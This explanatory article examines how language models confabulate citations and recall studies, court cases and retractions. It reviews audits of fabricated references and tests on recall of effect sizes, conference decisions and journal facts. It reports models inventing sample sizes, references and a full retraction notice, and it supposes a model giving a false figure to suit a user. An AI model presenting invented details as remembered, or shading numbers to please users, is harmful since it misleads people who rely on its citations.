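# Confabulation and faithful recall of cited sources by language models

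## Citing a study from memory, and what counts as confabulation

A large language model is a program that generates text using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to find, summarise and cite scientific papers, court decisions and other sources. The answers are often right about what a source concluded but wrong about its sample size, test statistic or year. Some researchers call the fluent invention of such details confabulation, a term borrowed from neurology.

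Suppose a student asks a chatbot about a hypothetical trial titled "Mindfulness training reduces exam anxiety in undergraduates", which had 143 participants. The chatbot answers that the training lowered anxiety and that 143 people took part. Both statements are correct, but the student has no way of telling where either came from.

### Memory, context and guesswork

A model's statement about a study can be based on memory, on text in its context, or on a guess.

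A model's memory comes from training. Developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well which token (a word or a fragment of one) comes next. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) puts the number of weights in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, at 175 billion. The trained model has no stored collection of texts to look things up in. If the words "143 undergraduates" appeared often enough near the trial's title, the weights may make "143" the likeliest continuation when someone asks for the sample size. Those words could have come from the article itself, its abstract, a press report or another paper's summary. Parametric memory is what a model can produce from its trained weights alone, with no document or search. A closed-book question is one the model has to answer under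 those conditions.

A model cannot remember a trial published a year after its training cutoff, however famous the trial became, because its training data contains little or nothing from after the cutoff.

The context is the text the model can read when it answers: the question, the earlier conversation, any files the user has supplied and any search results. With the trial's PDF in context, a model can copy the number from the methods section, even if the trial was published after the model's training cutoff. Even then, the answer may not come from the file.

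The remaining possibility is that the model guesses. A model that remembers nothing about this particular trial has still learned a lot about trials in general, and the title alone suggests much of what the study probably found. As in recall, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, one token is chosen, and the process repeats. Pantsar and Fabry point out that chatbots do not always take the most likely token, because choosing randomly among the top candidates makes the writing more varied. If the model remembers the sample size well, it puts most of the probability on "143"; otherwise it spreads the probability over 60, 80, 120, 212 and other plausible sizes, and one of these appears in the same typeface and tone as a remembered figure.

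The tone comes partly from post-training, when developers train the model further, largely on human judgements of its answers. A model trained only to predict the next word continues a text. Post-training makes it answer like a helpful assistant, so it usually responds to "How many participants were there?" with a number.

### Five levels of a claim about a source

"The model knows this paper" can mean several things, and they need separating.

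| Level | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A trial with this title exists | A search of bibliographic databases |
| Bibliographic record | These are its authors, journal and year | The database entry |
| Conclusion | The training reduced exam anxiety | The abstract |
| Details | The trial had 143 participants | The methods and results sections |
| Reading | The model has read the trial | The training data, or a log of files and searches |

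A model can easily get some facts about a study right and others wrong. It may name the right authors but the wrong year, or report the conclusion faithfully but miss the sample size by a hundred. Some facts are also easier to guess than others. A trial of mindfulness can have only a few outcomes, and one is much more likely than the others, so a guess at the result will often be right, while a guess at the exact sample size will nearly always be wrong.

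A model's claim to have read a trial is about the model's history, not the study. When a colleague claims to have read a paper, we expect at least a rough account of its methods. We can't expect this of a model, and an accurate account doesn't show that it read the paper. The full text may have been in the training data, yet the model can retrieve almost none of it. Or the model may reproduce the conclusion perfectly from other people's summaries, even though the article was never in the data.

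The same distinctions apply when a model cites a court decision: whether the case exists, its court and citation, its holding, details such as the vote or the damages, and whether the model has read the opinion.

Two audits from 2026 estimate how many non-existent sources have reached the scientific literature. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, writing in The Lancet, verified 97.1 million references in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), estimated a far larger number, 146,932 in 2025 alone. They checked 111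 million references from three preprint servers and the archive PubMed Central against bibliographic databases. They treated the share without a match before chatbots spread as the ordinary error rate, counted the excess, and projected the trend up to August over the rest of the year. Wider coverage explains part of the gap. The Lancet audit also left out all references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology reports, and an invented paper is less likely than a real one to have an identifier. Neither total measures how often models err, because both count only the references that remained in papers after whatever checking the authors did. The Lancet audit also could not distinguish references invented by chatbots from those invented by paper mills, the businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 that measured the models'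 own error rates and found that 19.9% to 91.4% of generated references were hallucinated, depending on the model and the date.

Both audits check whether cited papers exist, the easiest level to verify. Zhao and colleagues think it is more common, and harder to detect, for a real paper to be cited for a claim it does not make. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, takes a similar view in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), and calls the fabricated references the tip of the iceberg. Nobody has produced a comparable count for details, because they take more work to check. A database lookup can show that a title does not exist, but a person or program has to read the trial report to find out whether a trial had 143 participants.

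### What confabulation means

A confabulation is a specific statement that a model presents as known without support from either its memory of the source or a document in context. "Studies of this kind often recruit students" is too general to qualify. "I don't remember the number, but I would guess about a hundred" is specific enough, but is worded as a guess. Copying a wrong number from a faulty PDF is not confabulation either, because the document supports the number. Under this definition, a true statement can be a confabulation, and this is the part that needs defending.

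The word "confabulation" comes from the study of patients with damaged memories. Korsakoff described the phenomenon more than a century ago. Bortolotti's *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who has been married for thirty years. When someone asks how long he has been married, he says four months. When asked how he then has four children, he says they are adopted, which is also untrue. Henry is sincere, but he has no reliable memory to go on, so he fills the gap with whatever seems plausible given the rest of what he knows.

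The textbook description of confabulation, filling gaps in memory without intent to deceive, fits some patients better than others. According to the review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, Bonhoeffer distinguished two kinds in 1901, a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covers a hole in memory and a spontaneous, dream-like kind. Confabulations that arise in response to questions are now usually called "provoked". In *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Schnider (2013) studied patients who confabulated spontaneously, including a retired psychiatrist in hospital who kept leaving her therapy sessions because she was convinced that she had patients to see. Her memories of work were real but out of date. Schnider attributes such confabulation to damage to a part of the frontal lobe that normally signals when a memory does not belong to the present. Language models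 offer a parallel only to the provoked kind, as when a user asks for a number and the model, with no memory of one to draw on, produces a plausible number anyway.

Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, argues that a confabulation need not be false, though most clinical definitions require it to be. A patient with no access to his own biography may give his correct age by chance. A hypochondriac may "remember" a thyroid cancer on little or no evidence and turn out to have had one that no doctor detected. On Bernecker's account, neither man is remembering, because his claim lacks the right causal history. A genuine memory depends on an earlier representation, so that if the representation had been different, the memory would have been too.

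The same idea applies to the mindfulness trial, which enrolled 143 students. Suppose it had enrolled 90 and every text about it had given that number. A model that answers 143 for the actual trial is remembering the sample size only if it would have answered 90 in that case; otherwise, its answer is correct but not remembered.

Defining confabulation by its causes makes it hard to identify. Nobody can change the past or retrain a commercial model to see whether its answer would have been different, and a confabulated answer looks the same as a recalled one. Testers can therefore seldom tell from a single answer whether it is a confabulation, and have to rely on indirect evidence. Counting only false statements as confabulation would be easier, but it would treat lucky guesses as memory.

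### Rival terms

"Hallucination" is by far the most common word for chatbots' errors. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that it is usually defined as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided. That definition works well when a model misreports a document in its context, which is an important failure for citation. But people have since applied the word to a wide range of factual failures, and a single label hides their different causes. Pantsar and Fabry also object that to hallucinate is to have a perceptual experience without a stimulus, and there is no evidence that chatbots have perceptual experiences.

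Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in a narrower sense, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. A claim is arbitrary if the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given the same instructions sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C, a mutation, and at other times answers G12D. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

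This definition separates causes that "hallucination" groups together, and it suggests a way to detect confabulation by asking the same question repeatedly and checking whether the answers vary in meaning. But it is too narrow for citations. A model with no memory of the mindfulness trial might answer "120" every time because 120 is a typical size for such a study. The definition excludes that answer because it is stable, even though nothing supports it. It also excludes a lucky guess of 143, because that answer is not wrong. Technical usage may be loosening. The 2026 paper *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge, and treats inconsistency between answers as a consequence.

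The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that the right word for ChatGPT's output is "bullshit". They take the term from Harry Frankfurt, who distinguishes a bullshitter, who does not care what is true, from a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. In Pantsar and Fabry's summary of the argument, ChatGPT produces at least "soft" bullshit, which, unlike the "hard" kind, involves no intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. Pantsar and Fabry reply that even soft bullshit requires a speaker with an agenda, which a chatbot lacks.

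The proposal to call chatbot output bullshit makes an important point. True and false outputs come from the same process, so a correct citation is no evidence that the model checked anything. But the term is too broad for judging citations. If everything a chatbot produces is bullshit, the term covers both a sample size the model has memorised and one it has made up, and readers need to know which they are looking at. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) partly addresses this problem with a "Bullshit Index" that measures how indifferent a model is to truth.

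Pantsar and Fabry would drop all three metaphors, including "confabulation". They observe that philosophers of memory reserve "mnemonic confabulation" for people who seem to remember events from their own past, and a chatbot has no such past. They recommend plain words like "inaccurate" and "wrong". Their warning against treating chatbots as people is fair, and the definition above avoids the problem by referring only to a statement, how it is presented and what supports it. But "wrong" cannot replace "confabulated", because it describes only whether a statement is true. A reader deciding whether to rely on the next answer also needs to know what this one was based on.

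Lying differs from confabulation because a liar believes they have the right answer and gives a different one to mislead. Suppose a model reliably gives a study's sample size as 143 under neutral questioning, but gives 300 to a user who has asked for evidence from large trials. That would be closer to lying than to confabulation, because the model has the number in memory and outputs a different one.

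An honest guess differs from confabulation only in how it is presented. Suppose a model is asked for the sample size of a trial it doesn't remember. It may draw on the same general knowledge whether it answers "120" or "Probably somewhere between 50 and 200, but I don't remember this trial", but only "120" misleads the reader about the basis for the answer. A notice at the foot of the chat window that answers may contain mistakes doesn't make "120" an honest guess, because the notice applies equally to every answer and doesn't show readers which numbers to doubt.

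### Hard cases

Each claim in a model's answer should be classed separately as recall or confabulation. If a model correctly remembers the title, authors and conclusion of a mindfulness trial but invents a sample size of 212, the first three are recall and only the sample size is confabulation.

Bernecker calls the loss of detail over time "leveling" and holds that it is compatible with remembering because it preserves truth. For example, if there was a blue jay in the mulberry tree, then there was a bird in the tree. A model that answers "more than a hundred" from a faint trace is like someone who remembers only the bird. If it answers "212" from the same trace, it has added a detail that the trace did not contain.

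A model can also cite a nonexistent paper for a true claim. For example, a student asks for evidence that mindfulness helps with exam nerves, and the model writes a sentence that real trials support but credits it to two authors, a journal and a year that match no publication. The model may remember the claim from somewhere, but it has confabulated the existence of the source, along with any findings it attributes to that source. Such references are hard to spot by eye. CIDRAP reports that those in the Lancet audit were specific to their topic, correctly formatted and attributed to real researchers. In one 2025 paper on a technique in urinary surgery, 60% of the 30 references that the auditors could check were fabricated.

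A correct guess is harder to classify. Suppose a student asks what a certain team's mindfulness trial found, without giving the title, and the model has no memory of the trial. It answers that the training reduced anxiety, because trials of this sort tend to report a benefit. The answer is right, but it is still a confabulation, because the model would have given the same reply if the trial had found no effect. The case is somewhat different if the student supplies the full title and it states the direction of the effect. The claim that anxiety fell then has some support, though weak. If the model adds that the fall was statistically significant, or that it appeared in comparison with a control group, nothing in the title supports the addition.

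A wrong answer is not always a confabulation. Retraction Watch transposed two digits in the number of fabricated references found in the Lancet audit, giving 4,406 instead of 4,046. A model that learned the number from that article and repeats 4,406 is recalling its training text accurately. Asking the model again will not expose the error, because it will answer 4,406 every time.

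## Recognising a study without remembering its contents

A chatbot sometimes says that it knows a trial and then gives the wrong number of participants, much as people often recognise a face but cannot remember the name. Recognition means treating a source as familiar, or saying that one knows it. Recall means producing a fact about the source from parametric memory. Testers can check whether the two go together by asking a model, closed-book, whether it knows a paper and what that paper found.

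A "yes" to the first question proves little on its own. It may reflect an internal signal of familiarity, but a model may also answer "yes" for almost anything that sounds like a real paper.

### Fourteen familiar papers and no correct effect size

Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test as a side check in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*. They gave language models the data behind 180 published studies in psychology, economics and political science, and had the models redo the analyses. The studies all appeared before the models' training cutoffs, so the main model, Claude Opus 4.7, could have reproduced the published results by remembering them. To check this, the researchers also tested its memory without giving it the data.

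For each study, Claude received the paper's reference and a one-sentence claim that the paper had tested. The prompt told it to rely only on its training knowledge and not to guess. It then had to fill in a form:

- whether it knew the paper (yes, uncertain or no)
- a brief description of the finding
- the direction of the effect (positive, negative, null or unknown)
- the type of test statistic (z, t, F, chi-squared or r)
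- the value of that statistic
- the degrees of freedom, in two fields, because some tests have two such numbers
- the sample size
- its confidence in its recall, from 1 to 10

It could write "unknown" in any field it had no answer for.

Claude claimed to know 14 of the 180 papers, about 8%. Holtdirk and colleagues compared the effect sizes it recalled for these papers with the published ones, using Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. If students who took mindfulness training ended up half a standard deviation less anxious than the others, d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. None of Claude's values fell within 0.20 of the published d. When the same model had the data and could run the analysis, it came within 0.20 for half of the studies it managed to analyse.

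The prompt asks for a test statistic rather than Cohen's d, and the project's standard method converts that statistic to a correlation and then to d. For a simple comparison of two groups, the usual formulas reduce to d = 2t/√df, where df, the degrees of freedom, is the sample size minus two. The test is harder than it looks because d depends on the sample size as well as t. If the mindfulness trial, with its 143 participants, reported t = 3, its d would be 0.51. A model that recalled t = 3 correctly but gave the sample size as 60 would get a d of 0.79, outside even the wider margin.

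Fourteen papers is also a very small sample. A model with a one-in-five chance of getting each effect size right would get all fourteen wrong about 4% of the time.

The result is strange because guessing should have done better. A model that answered 0.4 for every paper would land within 0.20 of any published effect between 0.2 and 0.6, a range that includes many social science findings, so fourteen such guesses would probably have produced several hits. The likeliest explanation is that Claude left the statistic blank for many of the papers it claimed to know, leaving no effect size to compare. Holtdirk and colleagues do not report how often it answered "unknown". If it did so for most of the fourteen, it recognised the papers but did not invent the numbers it failed to recall, so it was not confabulating.

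Holtdirk and colleagues published no score for direction or sample size. A score for direction would have shown little, because annotators had written each claim to state a direction, and the model only had to repeat it. Sample size would have been a better test of recall, because the claim doesn't state it and it needs no conversion. The test also included no invented papers as controls, so we can't know how many nonexistent papers Claude would have claimed to know. The researchers also caution that a model that cannot recall an effect size may still have learned something from the paper that helps it choose a suitable analysis.

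### Remembering whether a conference accepted a paper

Claude claimed to know very little, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 behaved differently in a test reported in *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026). *PaperScorer* examined how well a program can predict whether a machine-learning conference will accept a paper. One of its sources was ICLR, a large conference that publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. GPT-5.5's training data runs to December 2025, so it might have remembered the 2025 decisions instead of judging the papers, but it could not have remembered the 2026 decisions, which came later.

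Konan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 in five different ways whether it remembered the decision on each of 200 ICLR papers, half of which had been accepted. They recorded how often it claimed to remember, and how often the decision it then gave was right.

| What the model received | 2025: claimed to remember | 2025: right when it claimed | 2026: claimed to remember | 2026: right when it claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
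| Title | 30% | 79% | 7% | 50% |
| Title and abstract | 22% | 65% | 4% | 75% |
| Title and abstract, with multiple-choice answers | 33% | 65% | 0% | – |
| First sentence after the abstract | 52% | 54% | 25% | 48% |
| A prompt worded as if it could search the web | 44% | 51% | 25% | 48% |

The 2026 papers serve as a control because GPT-5.5 could not have seen their decisions. Any claim to remember one is a confabulation, even if it turned out to be right. The model claimed at least once to remember the decision for 47 of the 107 papers from 2026, compared with 74 of the 92 from 2025. Its claims therefore carry some information, since it made them more often about papers whose decisions it could have seen. But they also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. A tester would have concluded that the model remembered fewer than a third of the 2025 decisions if they used only titles, and four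 fifths if they used all five prompts.

It is harder to tell whether GPT-5.5 remembered any decisions at all, but Konan and colleagues think it did not. It answered "accept" for 65% of the ICLR papers that it claimed to remember, so it would get many accepted papers right even without remembering the decisions. To correct for this, they used balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers. GPT-5.5 scored 44%, which is no better than chance, since a model that always answers "accept" scores 50%.

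That figure pools its claims, though, and the title-only result for 2025 looks better than chance, since the percentages correspond to 22 correct claims out of 28. The pattern is similar in a second set of papers, which the researchers collected from the preprint server arXiv. When GPT-5.5 saw only the title and claimed to remember, it was right 82% of the time for papers from 2024, but 33% for 2025 and 43% for 2026. Real memory of the older decisions would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency to say "accept" whenever a title seems familiar, if familiar papers are mostly accepted ones. Balanced accuracy for the title question alone would help separate the two explanations, but Konan and colleagues give only the pooled figure.

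Their other check supports their conclusion. GPT-5.5 had also read the papers and predicted each decision from the contents. If it had remembered the decisions, its predictions should have been more accurate for the papers it claimed to remember. For the 2025 papers, it was right on 57% of those it claimed to remember and 70% of the rest. Over both years, the difference was no larger than chance would produce.

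Other models claim to remember far less. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Konan and colleagues tested on a smaller sample, claimed to remember no ICLR decisions from the title and at most 4% under any wording. Its training data ended in January 2025, too early to include either year's decisions. GPT-5.5's training data also ended too early for the 2026 decisions, but it claimed to remember up to a quarter of them. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting papers, a model with an October 2023 cutoff answered that it did not know the publication outcome for 90% to 100% of papers, depending on the group. It named the right journal for at most one paper in each group. Claim rates therefore depend on how readily a model claims to recognise papers as well as on what it remembers, so they can't be used to compare how much different models know.

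### An abstract score too low for a failed attempt

Konan and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.5 remembered the contents of papers. They gave it a title, asked it to continue with the abstract, and compared the result with the real abstract using ROUGE-L. This score measures the longest series of words that appear in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side, relative to the texts' lengths. Identical texts score 1. GPT-5.5's averages ranged from 0.000 to 0.004, and no paper reached 0.5. The researchers conclude that it had no recall of the contents.

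The scores are too low to show that. Any two English abstracts on the same topic share words like "we", "the", "of" and "model", some of them in the same order. Two 150-word abstracts with only 15 words in common in this way score 0.1. An average of 0.004 would mean less than one shared word per abstract. A model that knew nothing about a paper and made up an abstract from its title would score far higher.

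Refusals explain the result better, but only if they were very short. Even a polite refusal of a dozen words that shared only a single "the" with a 150-word abstract would score about 0.01, so most of the replies must have had no words in common with the abstract. They may have been blank or a single word such as "unknown", or there may have been a scoring error. Konan and colleagues report neither the wording of the prompt nor the number of refusals, so the cause is unknown. Whatever it was, GPT-5.5 seems hardly to have attempted the task. A model may decline to reproduce an abstract because it does not remember it or because it avoids copying published text, and the score is the same in both cases.

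### Journals, affiliations and retractions

Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 64,055 articles published in 2021. In *Do large language models know basic facts about journal articles?* (Thelwall, 2026), he gave the model each article's title and abstract and asked for the journal, the year, the first author's affiliation and the number of citations, whereas the usual test asks for a paper's contents.

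Thelwall told the model to guess, after a pilot in which he asked it to "report" the facts and it often left fields blank or replied that the abstract did not contain the information. The scores therefore mix memory with guesswork, but they are still low. Among roughly a thousand articles that nobody had cited, GPT-4o-mini named the right journal for 2.7%, the right year for 30% and a right affiliation for 7%. For a similar number of the year's most cited articles, with a median of 784 citations, the figures were 33%, 48% and 14%. The affiliation scores are generous, since an answer counted if it matched any author's affiliation.

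Some of the apparent successes came from clues in the subject matter. Of all the journals, the model did best on Physical Review B, naming it correctly for 42% of its articles and answering Physical Review Letters for another 50%. An abstract about condensed matter physics narrows the choice to a few journals, and the model seems to have alternated between the two most likely. It was right for 0.3% of the articles from Energies, which shares its subject with many other journals. Similarly, an abstract about COVID-19 vaccines leaves only a few possible publication years.

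When asked for affiliations, the model often gave stock answers. It proposed the University of California, Berkeley for 1,845 articles in Physical Review B, which matched the first author's affiliation for 26 of them. For 2,727 articles in the engineering journal IEEE Access, it gave the placeholder "University of XYZ". But when Thelwall shuffled the model's affiliation guesses among the most cited articles, the share of matches fell from 13.6% to 1.2%, so the guesses did depend on the article, or at least on its topic.

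Larger models did better with famous articles. GPT-4.1, from 2025, named the journal for 57% of the most cited articles and 6% of the uncited ones. Five open-weight models scored closer to GPT-4o-mini. All of these models are now well behind the best, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. The gap between famous and obscure articles has probably lasted longer, because it depends on how often the training data mentions an article.

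Retractions show that a model can recognise an article and fail to recall facts about it in the same answer. A journal retracts an article by withdrawing it after publication, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. In a second study, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. All the retractions predated the models' cutoffs by at least nine months. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the articles as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 27B 16%, and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%.

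Luck doesn't explain those successes, and the models had evidently retained some information about the retractions from training. They almost never called a sound article retracted. When Thelwall tested them on 34,070 articles from eight journals, he counted 28 false claims of retraction and 48,803 correct answers. All three models also identified the same 14 retracted articles, whereas fewer than one such agreement would be expected if their answers were independent.

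When the models gave specific explanations, they usually got the details wrong. They often named the wrong journal and almost always gave the wrong volume number. In one case, Gemma correctly said that the journal had retracted a paper on superconductivity near room temperature, and gave "data fabrication" as a reason. According to the retraction notice, the paper misdescribed the origin of its materials, its measurements and its data processing, and others had questioned its data on electrical resistance. Gemma's reason is related to these problems, but the notice does not allege fabrication.

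The models were prompted to copy out any retraction notice, which encourages confabulation. One false claim, that a mathematical article had been retracted, came with a complete notice in which only the article's title was true. The notice named a journal, listed three earlier papers that the article had supposedly plagiarised, cited a publishing-ethics body's guidelines, and gave a DOI (the permanent identifier of an online publication) ending in "xxxx".

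The low rates of 12% to 18% may understate what the models had stored. When they answered that an article was not retracted, their stated reason was often that nothing in the supplied text suggested a retraction, so they were relying on the context instead of memory. Models are even less likely to mention a retraction when nobody asks about it. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025), in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, used GPT-4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable studies, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

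### Court decisions, where the conclusion is not the easy part

Court decisions do not fit the pattern that the retraction results suggest, in which models retain the main fact about a source better than its details. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested four models with 14 kinds of question about American federal cases. The models are now several generations old, so their error rates are of historical interest, but the comparison between kinds of question is still useful. The table shows how often GPT-4, the best of the four, erred when given a question without worked examples.

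| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | 20% | 24% | 17% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 62% | 73% | 61% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 95% | 92% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 40% | 49% | – |
| What were the facts of the case? | at least 46% | at least 75% | at least 71% |
| What was the central holding? | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% |

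A case's holding is the legal principle it establishes, which is the closest equivalent to a paper's conclusion. GPT-4 got the holding wrong for at least 60% of Supreme Court cases. It always correctly named the court that decided them, but this shows very little about its recall, because the prompt included each case's citation to U.S. Reports, a series that contains only Supreme Court decisions. It made many more errors when naming lower courts, where the citation leaves 13 or 94 possibilities.

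Dahl and colleagues conclude that errors increase with the complexity of the question. Holdings were harder than some simple facts, such as whether a case existed or which way the court ruled, and in the lower courts they were also harder than the citation. But GPT-4 was wrong about the author of a Supreme Court opinion 80% of the time, and it is impossible to tell whether it did worse on holdings, because the researchers measured the two differently. They checked its answers about authors against a database covering 5,000 cases at each level of court. They had no database of correct holdings, so they took 100 cases per level, asked for each holding twice, with some randomness in the answers, and counted an error if the two answers contradicted each other. This method misses errors when both answers are wrong but consistent, so the true error rate for holdings may be much higher than the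 measured 60%.

Refusals complicate the comparison further, because Dahl and colleagues counted them as non-errors. When they asked GPT-4 for any quotation from an appeals court opinion, it erred in 0.1% of cases. When they added three worked examples to the prompt, it erred in 64%. The examples probably led it to answer where it had previously declined, rather than making it forget the opinions.

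GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4, gives the plainest example of a model saying that a case exists without recalling its details. When Dahl and colleagues asked it whether district court cases existed, it was wrong only 0.1% of the time, far less often than GPT-4, but it named the wrong court for 82% of them. It made so few errors about existence because it almost always said yes, and every case in the main test was real. Dahl and colleagues also used fake cases to demonstrate this tendency. Because of it, a "yes" from such a model is not evidence that it knows the case.

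Whether the court affirmed or reversed the lower court's decision is the closest counterpart to the direction of an effect in a trial. There are two possible answers, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. GPT-4 was wrong for 40% of Supreme Court cases and 49% of appeals court cases, and GPT-3.5 was wrong for 50% of both. The title of the mindfulness trial reveals its result, but the name of a court case usually contains only the names of the parties, which don't show who won.

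## Why titles and authors are remembered better than numbers

Models remember famous articles better than obscure ones, as Thelwall's tests of journal names showed, and the usual explanation is repetition. Every paper that cites the mindfulness trial lists its title and authors, and so do reading lists, blog posts and library catalogues. Other writers also repeat the conclusion in their own words, for example that mindfulness eased students' exam nerves or that anxiety fell after the training. They mention the sample size less often, so the number 143 may appear only in the article, its abstract and a table in some later review.

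Whether a model retains a fact about a paper depends on how often the fact appears in the training data and how much information it adds to what the model has already learned. For example, a paper's title might appear 200 times, its conclusion 50 times and its sample size five times.

### Learning and forgetting during training

A model learns a fact in small steps and loses part of it between them. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, observed this in OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. They had GPT-4 write 120 short passages about fictional entities, such as a government of Mars, that could not have appeared in OLMo's earlier training data. They then resumed OLMo's ordinary training and added the passages. In some runs they repeated the same passage ten times, 100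 training steps apart, while in others they used a new paraphrase each time or showed the passage only once. Throughout, they measured the probability OLMo assigned to the correct endings of test sentences.

The probability jumped after each exposure, then fell as training moved on to other text. Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed, with each doubling of the number of steps since the last exposure removing about the same share of the gain. Gains therefore build up only if the model sees the fact again before the last gain has disappeared. If mentions of the mindfulness trial are spread evenly through the training data, the gaps between mentions of its sample size are forty times as long as those between mentions of its title.

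Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", an interval between exposures to a fact beyond which a model never learns it, however long training lasts. They extrapolated this threshold from the forgetting curves rather than observing it directly, and they expect it to differ between kinds of fact.

The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo gained more from each exposure to a fact than the 1-billion-parameter version. Versions further along in training gained no more than earlier ones. The researchers suggest that extra training data helps mainly because it repeats more facts often enough for the model to learn them, not because it makes the model learn faster.

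The experiment offers only weak support for the idea that paraphrasing gives conclusions an advantage over titles, which always recur in the same words. Identical copies produced a larger immediate gain but faster forgetting, and the two methods were about equal by the end of the run. The difference in forgetting was small, and in the latest version of OLMo it had disappeared on reworded test sentences. A clearer benefit of paraphrasing was that OLMo did almost as well on reworded sentences as on sentences copied from the passage. This matters for conclusions because users seldom phrase a question in a paper's own words.

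### Two bits per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts fit into a model of a given size. They generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and trained models only on these biographies. Because they drew the facts at random from lists of known length, they could calculate how much information the biographies contained.

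Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A value with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so one university out of 300 takes 8.2 bits and one birth date out of 67,200 takes 16. The place of work takes no additional bits because it follows from the employer. A model doesn't need to store a fact separately if it can derive it from something else it has stored.

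When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and designs. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At the higher rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain.

Ordinary training data is much messier than these biographies, and the mess interferes most with learning rare facts. When the researchers added seven parts of junk text to each part of useful text, the model's capacity to store useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if each fact appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if it appeared 1,000 times. Putting a label in front of the useful text, like the domain name of a reliable website, reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one. A sample size that appears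 only five times is well below the range they tested.

### The bits in the mindfulness trial

The same arithmetic works for the hypothetical trial. Before seeing the result, someone familiar with the field might put the odds at 80% that the training reduced anxiety, 15% that it made no clear difference and 5% that it made anxiety worse. On average, learning the direction then provides

0.80 × log₂(1/0.80) + 0.15 × log₂(1/0.15) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.26 + 0.41 + 0.22 ≈ 0.9 bits.

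The expected result takes only 0.3 bits to store by itself, compared with 2.7 for a null result and 4.3 for a harmful effect, so unsurprising conclusions take the least information to store. When the user supplies a title that states the direction of the result, the model has almost nothing left to remember.

If the prior probability of a sample size of 143 is 1 in 500, remembering that exact number takes log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits, ten times as many as the direction. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reaches the same figure for the founding year of an institution, which could be any of about 500 years. Rounder or vaguer numbers take fewer bits. If one such trial in 50 has exactly 120 participants, "120" takes 5.6 bits, and if a quarter of trials have between 100 and 200, that range takes only 2.

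This explains why models retain directions more easily than sample sizes, but not why they retain titles more easily. At a modest five bits per word, the seven-word title of the mindfulness trial contains 35 bits, nearly four times as much as the trial's sample size. Models remember titles despite their length, so the advantage must come mostly from repetition.

The main obstacle to remembering sample sizes is too few exposures in training, not a shortage of space. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters could hold 810 billion bits. The sample sizes of 100 million papers, at 9 bits each, would fill about a thousandth of that, leaving room to store which number belongs to which paper. But the estimate of 2 bits assumes that the model sees each fact 1,000 times, and it sees most sample sizes only a handful of times.

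Li tested the recall of rare facts by asking 93 open-weight models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, questions of increasing obscurity. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although their reasoning had improved a great deal. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, when asked about a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations, could not reliably name the person's subfield and one real work, co-author or affiliation.

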